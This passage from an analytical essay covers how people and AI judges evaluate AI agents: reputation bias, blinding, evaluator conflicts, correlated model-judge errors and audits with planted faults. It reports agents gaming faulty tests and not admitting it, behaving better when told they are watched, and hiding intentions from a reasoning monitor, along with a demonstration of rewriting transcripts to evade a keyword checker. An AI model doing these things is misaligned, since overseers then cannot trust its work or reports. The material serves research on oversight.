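The experiment also tested more than a name, because the page gave the model's release year, scores for its abilities and a comparison with related models. And people rated their general impression of a model after different conversations with it, rather than marking one piece of work.

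Morabito and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the preference data behind public leaderboards reflects expectations at least as much as the models themselves. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes arenas, websites that rank models by users' votes, where people choose between two anonymous answers, so they see no equivalent of the introductory page.

Other experiments on what people believe about a model point in different directions:

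- **A modest description can lower ratings.** Of 365 people in an experiment by Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, those who picked a small "eco-friendly" model were less satisfied with it and thought its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. But people picked the model themselves, so the two groups may have differed from the start.
- **Expectations can also wear off.** In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people expected to do better at a pointing task with AI support that was really a sham. Their ratings after the task were no higher than without it.
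- **The maker's country may not matter much.** Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate the same chatbot, introduced either as the American "DiscoveryAI" or as the Chinese "ZhengheAI". People put less trust in the Chinese one's character beforehand, but it changed their opinions about as much. So there was no counterpart here to judges favouring compatriots, although losing an argument to a chatbot is very different from grading one, and an invented name has no track record.

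None of these experiments had people judge the same agent's trace under different model names. The evidence that reputation biases people who oversee agents is therefore mostly indirect, and comes from sport and from people's impressions of chatbots.

Researchers could easily test this by taking finished tasks like those in the Magentic-UI study, where people accepted 11 of 24 wrong results (46%), and randomly putting either a famous or an unknown name on each trace. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted errors from 46% to 60%, they would need about 200 verdicts on wrong results under each name, and more if each person gave several. The study would be much larger than the Magentic-UI one but not expensive.

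### When the evaluator is also an AI

Developers often use an AI model to score the output of AI systems. Names can also affect these scores, but the effect on models is a poor guide to the effect on people. In the experiment with Queneau's stories, labels affected models' judgements far more than people's, whereas Nahar and colleagues found that labels barely affected three models' ratings of fallacies. The two studies used different models, and they also differed in task, because judging style is more a matter of taste than finding a fault in an argument.

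The most dramatic results come from a small study, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), which had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each write ten short blog posts and vote for the best post on each topic. False names moved the votes by up to 50 percentage points. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time when no names were shown, 60% when the true names were shown and 18.5% when its posts carried Gemini's name.

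Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without names but only 11.3% when it saw that they were Gemini's, so loyalty alone doesn't explain the result. The models seem to have been responding to reputation, which they may have picked up from their training data. Three judges and ten topics are too few to generalise safely about either company's name.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed reputation from the labels by using only "your own selection" and "another language model". Ten models scored sets of story ingredients that they or other models had picked from a fixed list. The "own" label raised scores by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale compared with "another", whether or not the label was true.

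A judge's supposed identity can affect its assessments, as can the author's. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models which model they were and had them assess products and job candidates associated with different AI systems. Telling Gemini that it was Gemini made its assessments more favourable to the Gemini side in all 12 versions of the test with that model.

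Hiding names made almost no difference in a much larger medical study, although the evidence so far seems to make a strong case for it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, and then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. They measured self-preference by comparing the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the self-preference is +2.

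On the 200 questions that Ansari and colleagues tested both with and without names, the models favoured their own answers by an average of 1.240 places in this within-performance comparison when the names were hidden. Showing the names reduced that preference by only 0.094 places.

Names could still have affected the rankings, even though the change was small. If the name Claude Opus 5 led every judge to rank that model's answer one place higher, the measure would stay the same, because it subtracts the other judges' rankings. As in sport, this comparison can't detect the effect of a reputation that all the judges share.

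The rankings alone also can't show which judge was right, and the doctors' review that Ansari and colleagues planned was incomplete. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) includes doctors' verdicts on answers from four systems. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, but its rankings of the systems correlated slightly negatively with the doctors' (−0.20), so the self-preference seems to have been a mistake, at least in that case.

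### Why hiding the name may not hide the author

The most likely explanation for the medical result is that a model prefers answers written in its own style. Chae and colleagues' experiment supports this, because the models selected story ingredients from a fixed list, and those selections had no prose style. With the labels removed, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of each model's selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

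A simple program could still match a selection to the right one of the ten models 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. So work can be recognisable without the judge favouring it.

Evaluators who aren't shown a model's name may still recognise the model by its style, and any reputation bias then returns. Suppose a famous name adds 6 points to a score out of 100, and evaluators who don't see the name still recognise the model half the time. Hiding the name then removes only 3 of the 6 points on average. Researchers could check how well the blinding worked by asking evaluators after each rating to guess which model they had rated.

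Alternatively, the evaluator may not know who wrote the answer and may simply like its style. Then there is no reputation bias to remove, but a model can still gain from its style. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked about 1.3 places higher, even after they controlled for which model wrote it.

Human voters may also recognise a model when its name is hidden. Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government, has collected about 137,000 decisive votes on anonymous answers from 116 models, and *What Wins a Vote?* notes that the models present their answers differently. Chatbot Arena throws out votes if a model reveals its identity. The rule is sensible, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that researchers identified the makers of 64 unreleased models there mainly by asking "Who are you?" But it can't stop a regular user from recognising a model by its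 headings and bullet points.

One could adjust the scores for length and formatting, as researchers have done for Chatbot Arena's ranking. The ranking changed, but they couldn't tell whether they had removed a bias or a real sign of quality, because good formatting can make an answer more useful.

Hiding which agent produced a trace is probably even harder, since the agent's plans, commands and mistakes may all help identify it. Rewriting every trace in one neutral style could help, but it would give evaluators a different view of the performance and might remove an unusual detail that reveals a failure.

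### Evaluators with ties to the maker

Hiding names can't help when evaluators work at the company that made the system. Evaluators' ties can also be much looser than employment, and the study by Feng and colleagues gives a rare chance to measure one.

A study compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence, a specialised AI tool for doctors. The evaluators were 149 American doctors, who didn't know which system had written which answer. OpenEvidence did best on all five criteria, and on accuracy its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. The company behind OpenEvidence generated the surveys and emailed them to the doctors, under a plan agreed with the researchers, and the questions came from its own users.

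About half of the doctors had an OpenEvidence account. OpenEvidence did well with both groups, but its advantage was smaller among doctors without an account. Perhaps its users had grown used to its answers, which would be another case of style influencing evaluations despite the blinding. Or doctors who already liked that kind of answer may have been more likely to sign up.

The choice of questions may also have mattered. OpenEvidence's margin for accuracy was 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, an existing medical benchmark. A company can therefore influence an evaluation without influencing any evaluator, by supplying questions that suit its product. This isn't necessarily improper, because a tool built for doctors' everyday questions should do well on them.

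Funding can also tie a benchmark to an AI developer. Pardasani and Singh (2026) mention in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a leading benchmark. That funding is a reason to ask who controlled the questions and who saw them, but it doesn't show that any score was wrong.

The developer decides who gets access for the most sensitive evaluations. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

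In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

The right to publish without a veto is probably the most valuable part of these arrangements, because it prevents a company from suppressing a bad report. Redaction is harder to assess, because a company has legitimate secrets but readers can't tell whether a missing passage would have changed their minds.

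These rules leave a conflict of interest. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, much as a skating judge has a reason to please the federation that appoints them. This doesn't establish that evaluations are biased, because the evaluator also has a reputation for independence to protect and could even be too harsh in order to look impartial. Neither company's statement contains evidence about which motive is stronger.

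It would also be difficult to find out. When a developer gives one organisation special access, nobody without a tie to the developer sees the same evidence, so the organisation's assessment can't be checked against an independent one, as a judge's mark can on a skating panel. OpenAI's four assessors could partly check one another if their scopes overlapped, but all four would still depend on OpenAI for access.

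## Which scoring reforms would improve human evaluation of AI agents?

Dropping extreme scores and adding evaluators can't correct a mistake that every evaluator shares. The most promising reform is therefore to let some evaluators see the work in a different way, but this only helps if the scoring method keeps what they find.

### When the odd mark is the right one

Suppose five people mark an agent's work out of 10. Four see a clean trace and give it 9. The fifth also has access to the files, finds that the agent never changed one of them, and gives it 4.

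The plain mean of the five marks is 8. The trimmed mean drops the 4 and one of the 9s, which raises the score to 9. This removes the only informed mark, and the median would also be 9. The plain mean isn't much better, because an 8 still suggests good work. It would be more sensible to ask the fifth reviewer, who gave the 4, what went wrong. Once the other four see the untouched file, they will probably change their marks.

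Some evaluation software would treat the fifth reviewer as the problem. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes a tool that scores AI output with a panel of model judges. The tool offers a trimmed mean and uses statistical outliers to identify "rogue judges". An outlying judge may well be broken, but it could also be the only one with a good view.

### How much is a second view worth?

In another illustration, a fault shows in an agent's trace 60% of the time and in the files 60% of the time, independently. A reviewer notices a visible fault 70% of the time, and a single flag is enough to trigger a check. If all five reviewers read the trace, the chance that they catch the fault is

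$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.3^5) \approx 0.60$$

More reviewers can't raise this above 60%, because the other faults don't show in the trace. If three reviewers read the trace and two look at the files, the chance is

$$1 - \left[1 - 0.6\,(1 - 0.3^3)\right] \times \left[1 - 0.6\,(1 - 0.3^2)\right] \approx 0.81$$

Even two reviewers, one on each view, would catch 66% of faults, which is more than five reviewers catch with the trace alone.

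The gain from splitting reviewers between the trace and the files depends on letting a single flag trigger a check. If three of the five reviewers had to flag the fault, they would catch it 50% of the time when all five read the trace, but only 38% of the time when they split up, because the two looking at the files could not reach three flags on their own. An organisation that pays for a second view and then takes a majority vote could therefore catch fewer faults than if everyone had read the trace.

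The views must also be reasonably independent, so an agent's log and its own summary make a poor pair if the agent can affect both. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested a stronger alternative with coding agents, using a signed record of every command, which the agents couldn't edit. Some tasks had faulty tests that no correct program could pass, so passing them required cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180, always by adding a special case to its code to satisfy the faulty test.

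Across three Claude models, a model judge caught all 55 cheats even when it read only the agent's final report, while automatic rules applied to the independent record caught 27. But the judge's task was easy, because the agents admitted every cheat when Ghosh asked them for a report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus admitted none of their 52. Asking an agent what it did, and what the user should know, is therefore an improvement that takes very little effort.

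Judging an agent from its logs may not always work, since the agent could lie or change them. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh rewrote an agent's transcript to hide two commands from a simple keyword checker, but the signed record still contained them. Sonnet never altered its transcript in 40 trial runs, so the signed record is a precaution against behavior that Ghosh didn't observe. Ghosh concludes that a judge should read the signed record rather than be replaced by rules, which seems right.

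Evaluators also need enough time to use the second view. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked financial briefs with planted errors and could look up lines in the original statements. It caught about a third of the errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. A reviewer who can open every file but has time for only one is in much the same position as the AI reviewer with one lookup.

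### Separating the facts from the verdict

An evaluation of an AI agent could copy skating's technical panel by having one person establish what the agent changed and another decide whether the work was good enough. In the pizza order, the first person would open the cart and count the items, so neither would have to rely on the log.

*SpecOps* (2026) describes an automated version for testing agents. An AI "Investigator" looks for changes in the test environment and reports them to a "Judge", which compares all the evidence with what should have happened. In one case the Judge found that an agent had signed an email "[your name]" instead of "David".

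This arrangement should remove errors about what happened, including those caused by a reviewer's trust in a famous model. Findlay's skating experiment suggests that it won't remove reputation bias from opinions about quality. It also means that a fact-checker's mistake reaches every judge, so the judges should be able to look at the evidence and send back a doubtful finding.

A fact-checker may also need to question results that look perfect. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports eight cases in which agents found a benchmark's answers online. An accuracy score counts these answers as successes, and only the log shows where they came from.

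### Ranking agents and finding rare faults

Averaging works well for ranking agents because independent mistakes largely cancel out over many marks, and mistakes that affect every agent equally don't change the order. But it also gives each mark very little weight. If five reviewers each mark 500 tasks, changing a single 9 to a 4 lowers an agent's average by only 0.002 points. If that 4 came from someone who saw the agent delete a customer's data, it may be the most important mark in the evaluation.

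*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. When evaluators search for a rare event such as a deleted database, they can easily check each suspected case by hand, so the search should miss as few cases as possible, even if it produces some false alarms.

Human reviewers often have doubts that their fellow reviewers don't share. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in a simulated workplace, had two people review each of 99 tasks and say whether its situation was realistic. The other reviewer agreed with 92.1% of yes answers but only 30.0% of no answers. These figures imply that both reviewers doubted 3 tasks and only one doubted another 14. A rule that required two doubts would have ignored those 14. Reviewers almost always gave the same answer after reading a second run of the task, so their doubts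 weren't careless and are worth checking, though they may be wrong.

The price is false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain a serious fault, and five reviewers have the two views described above. Each reviewer also wrongly flags 5% of clean runs, independently of the others. Leaving aside lucky flags on faulty runs, the results are:

| Flags needed to trigger a check | Faults caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 clean runs |
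|---|---|---|
| One | 8.1 | 224 |
| Two | 6.5 | 22 |
| Three | 3.8 | 1 |

If a check takes ten minutes, the single-flag rule requires about 39 hours of checking per 1,000 runs. That is worthwhile if the faults are security holes, but not if they are typing errors. Requiring two flags would reduce the checking but miss some faults that only one person noticed. It might be better to require evidence, so that a single reviewer can trigger a check by pointing to a line in a file, but not by merely feeling uneasy.

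*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar rule on model judges. Fourteen models checked AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the systems that wrote it. The models approved nearly all of the good feedback but usually rejected less than a quarter of the bad. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the bad feedback. When four objections were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9% of the bad feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the good.

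About 7.5% of the feedback was bad, so in 1,000 items the four-objection rule would reject about 23 of the 75 bad ones and 42 of the 925 good ones. It catches more bad items than a majority vote does, but it still misses more than two-thirds of them because most of the judges were too lenient. Jain and colleagues needed the human labels to choose four as the threshold, so other tasks may need a different number.

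A flag shouldn't automatically fail the agent. In *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, a flag only marks a run for review. The score becomes untrustworthy if the flagged behaviour changed the final verdict, so a blocked cheating attempt needn't invalidate the result. An organisation can average the marks for the ranking and also send any mark backed by evidence of a serious fault to someone who can investigate.

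### Why panels of AI judges share mistakes

Developers who can't afford five people may use nine models instead. This seems to bring a lot of independent opinions cheaply, but the models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but only as one if their errors are perfectly correlated.

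Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models was 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

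The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimates that it would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had kept the same individual error rates but erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Across four sets of questions, established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they used correct answers to estimate each judge's reliability.

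People did better, with Kohli estimating that a group of ten would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. But this comparison favors people because the majority of them defined the correct answer, so a misconception that most people share counts as the truth. The estimate also assumes that people err independently on each item, which the raters in the pizza example certainly wouldn't do.

The sentence task is very different from reading an agent's trace, and newer models have replaced the ones Kohli tested. Still, two other papers found similar results. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that the size of a model jury mattered less than how dependent its members' errors were on one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different type of judge, called a decision model, even when it tested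 each company's more advanced version.

Judges can also share mistakes with the systems they judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. This raises the scores of models weaker than the judge and, in some cases, of models from the judge's own company.

Mixing people and models may therefore be more useful than adding models. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI agents reviewed the files that developers write to instruct AI agents, and found only 1.3–3.9% of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised. In several cases the AI reviewer followed the instructions it was supposed to be checking. These files are unusually hard to review because no automatic test can show whether they are right, but they illustrate why an organisation shouldn't replace its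 last human reviewer with another model.

### What trimming can do for AI evaluation

Trimming does help against a judge whose scores are sometimes badly wrong. For instance, a model may fail to give its scores in the required format, and the software may record a zero. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) reports that this happened to the smallest judge on 33% of the items in one multilingual test, though the average over 13 judges was 3.4%.

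Acharya and colleagues scored answers on several qualities at once and combined three judges' scores with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When they corrupted 30% of the judges' scores by replacing them with random extremes, the geometric median had a typical error of 1.18, compared with about 1.45 for the plain mean. With uncorrupted scores, the geometric median was at most 6.4% less accurate than the mean.

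Their most dramatic result, in which the mean's error was about 540 times as large, is less useful because it depended on scores far outside the permitted range, such as 5,000 out of 4. Any sensible program would reject those scores. When they added unbiased noise instead, the plain mean was slightly better. They also corrupted each judge's scores separately, so the experiment doesn't show that the median can fix an error shared by the whole panel.

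The choice of average can matter even without a faulty judge. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models on legal consultations, uses the median of three model judges. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67. On the two parts of the test that need the most professional judgement, switching to the mean would have moved more than half of the scores by over 0.05. This doesn't show which average is closer to the truth.

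In RLHF, a dishonest rater can do more damage than an outlying judge can in sport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under an existing method, one strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the rater claims a strong preference about something that nobody, including the rater, cares about, and so gains a great deal of influence over everything else.

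They also prove that if no rater can ever gain by misreporting, then with $k$ raters the method can guarantee no more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average benefit. This limit comes from voting theory, where a rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and both can be terrible for everyone else.

The proposed compromise is to fit a separate reward model to each rater's choices, take the median of each parameter across the models, and allow for uncertainty by choosing the behaviour with the best worst-case estimate. Under further assumptions, this leaves raters little reason to lie and approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and choices grow. These are mathematical results, so they don't show how often real raters try to manipulate training. The method protects against a dishonest minority, but it doesn't help if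 ten honest raters all watched the same misleading video.

### Hiding names and choosing evaluators

Blind evaluation takes little effort when evaluators compare finished answers. In *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Khan (2026) removed names from five models' answers, stripped out distinctive formatting where possible and shuffled the order for each judge. Shuffling is worthwhile because the order can change the verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, even one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the same two answers swapped places.

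Khan didn't compare blind rankings with named ones, so the study doesn't show how much bias the procedure removed. In the large medical study described earlier, hiding names barely reduced the models' preference for their own answers. The case for blinding people who read agent traces is still mostly an inference from sport. But blinding takes little effort, so developers should do it unless the reviewer needs to know the model, for example to look for a known weakness in it.

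Appointing judges independently addresses conflicts of interest that blinding can't remove. *DLawBench* applies a simple version to its model judges by barring each one from scoring models from its own company and averaging the other two judges' scores. This avoids an obvious conflict but doesn't guarantee that the judges' errors are independent. In Kohli's panel, the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies.

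A body other than the developer would have to choose human evaluators, pay them and get them access. Getting access is the hardest of these. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that in the most extensive independent assessment so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the published version. A planned check of how much computing power went to safety was also dropped midway. They work at Apollo Research, which assesses AI companies itself and so has an interest in stronger access, but their complaint is specific. Appointing evaluators independently would be only a partial improvement if they couldn't publish the evidence.

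Making evaluators anonymous to the public seems the least promising reform. Anonymity showed no sign of reducing bias in skating, though publishing judges' names in freeski didn't prevent favouritism either. AI raters may still have good reasons to stay anonymous, especially low-paid contractors who review disturbing material. A developer could publish each rater's marks under a permanent code, along with their employer and any financial ties, so that outsiders could look for patterns without learning anyone's name.

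As with sports judges, raters also shouldn't see one another's marks until they have submitted their own.

### Testing reviewers with planted faults

Gymnastics audits compare each judge with the panel or with experts, which can penalise a judge for seeing what others missed. Secretly adding a fault to an AI agent's work avoids this problem. The auditor knows the right answer, so a reviewer who finds the fault gets credit even if everyone else disagrees.

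Other industries already use tests with known answers. Pistillo and colleagues point out that American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and that clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator already knows. They propose placing faults, such as a backdoor in code, throughout an AI company's internal work, then measuring how many get past both automatic monitors and human reviewers.

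It makes sense to test the whole process, since most of an agent's work never reaches a person. Pistillo and colleagues report that automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50. Even excellent reviewers wouldn't help much if the monitors passed them the wrong 50. Apollo has already tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers.

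Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 8 of 20 planted faults and 12 real ones. If they catch 40% of both kinds, there were about 30 real faults and they missed 18. But with only 20 planted faults, the true catch rate could easily be from 20% to 60%, so there could be from about 20 to 60 real faults.

The planted faults must also be as hard to find as real ones. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 75% of the silent defects in the billing program but only 8% of those in another task. An auditor could make the same reviewers look good or bad by choosing which kind to plant. A company that tests its own reviewers has a reason to choose easy faults, so someone else should choose them. Someone must also remove every planted fault before anyone uses the code.

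### The reforms compared

| Reform | Error it reduces | What it needs | Main cost | Tested on AI evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second independent view | Errors shared through one view | Evidence the agent can't edit, and a rule that lets one flag trigger a check | Reviewers' time and false alarms | Partly, by Ghosh with model judges |
| Separate fact-checkers | Wrong beliefs about what the agent did | Access to the files or accounts the agent changed | An extra stage, which can pass the same mistake to every judge | Automated systems such as *SpecOps* use it; little evidence with people |
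| Blind evaluation | Reputation bias | Removal of names and recognisable style | Loss of useful context | Yes, with model judges, where it made little difference to self-preference |
| Independent appointment | Leniency towards an employer or client | Outside funding, access and the right to publish | Slower evaluation and exposure of company secrets | In use, but its effect on human evaluators is unknown |
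| Audits with planted faults | Carelessness, and faults reviewers regularly miss | Realistic faults chosen by an outsider | Preparation, and the risk of leaving a fault in place | On monitors and volunteers, but apparently not on AI companies' own reviewers |
| Trimming or medians | Occasional extreme marks from one judge | At least three judges | Loss of a correct dissenting mark | Yes, on model judges with artificial errors |
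| Public anonymity | Outside pressure on evaluators | A trusted body that knows the names | Outsiders can't check for conflicts of interest | Apparently not |

### The main objections

One objection to these reforms is that they take too much time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that comprehensive testing of agents is too expensive for most organisations that use them. Labelling the extra feedback for the study by Jain and colleagues took an estimated 200 hours. In *UserSWE*, an AI agent applies the checklist, but people still spend about one person-day per batch reading runs to keep it up to date.

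However, similar systems can need very different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Choosing a system that needs less checking could save an organisation more than dropping its reviewers would. The organisation could also reserve the second view for actions that are hard to reverse and a random sample of the rest.

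More information can also increase false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen and Zheng, 2026), five models oversaw 19 compliance tasks using more or less detailed traces. The models found nearly all the errors either way, because the evidence against a wrong answer was always visible. But with more elaborate traces, some models rejected more correct work, often because they couldn't tell which evidence belonged to which option. Clear labels eliminated this confusion, but the models still rejected some correct work unnecessarily. A second view should therefore make a particular fact easier to check, not just give the reviewer more to read.

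Letting judges see enough of an agent's files to catch every fault raises a serious privacy problem, because those files can contain passwords, medical details or a customer's messages. A fact-checker could instead answer narrow questions, such as whether the agent emailed the right person, and pass only the answers to the judges. That would protect the customer, but the judges couldn't notice a problem nobody thought to ask about.

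Finally, agents may adapt to checks they know about. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 impossible tasks under normal instructions. It cheated on 8 when the instructions added that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and on 6 when they said a person would review the work. This helps a company that reviews everything, but if the company announces reviews during testing and drops them afterwards, the test results will be too optimistic. Pistillo and colleagues note that people also behave differently when they suspect a test.

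Adaptation through training is harder to deal with. If developers reward an agent for satisfying both the trace and the file check, training will favour faults that escape both. Ghosh cites research in which developers trained a model too hard against a monitor of its reasoning, and the model learned to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. Developers should therefore keep at least one view out of training and use it only for audits. They will be tempted to train on what it finds, and each time they do, they will need a new view for audits.
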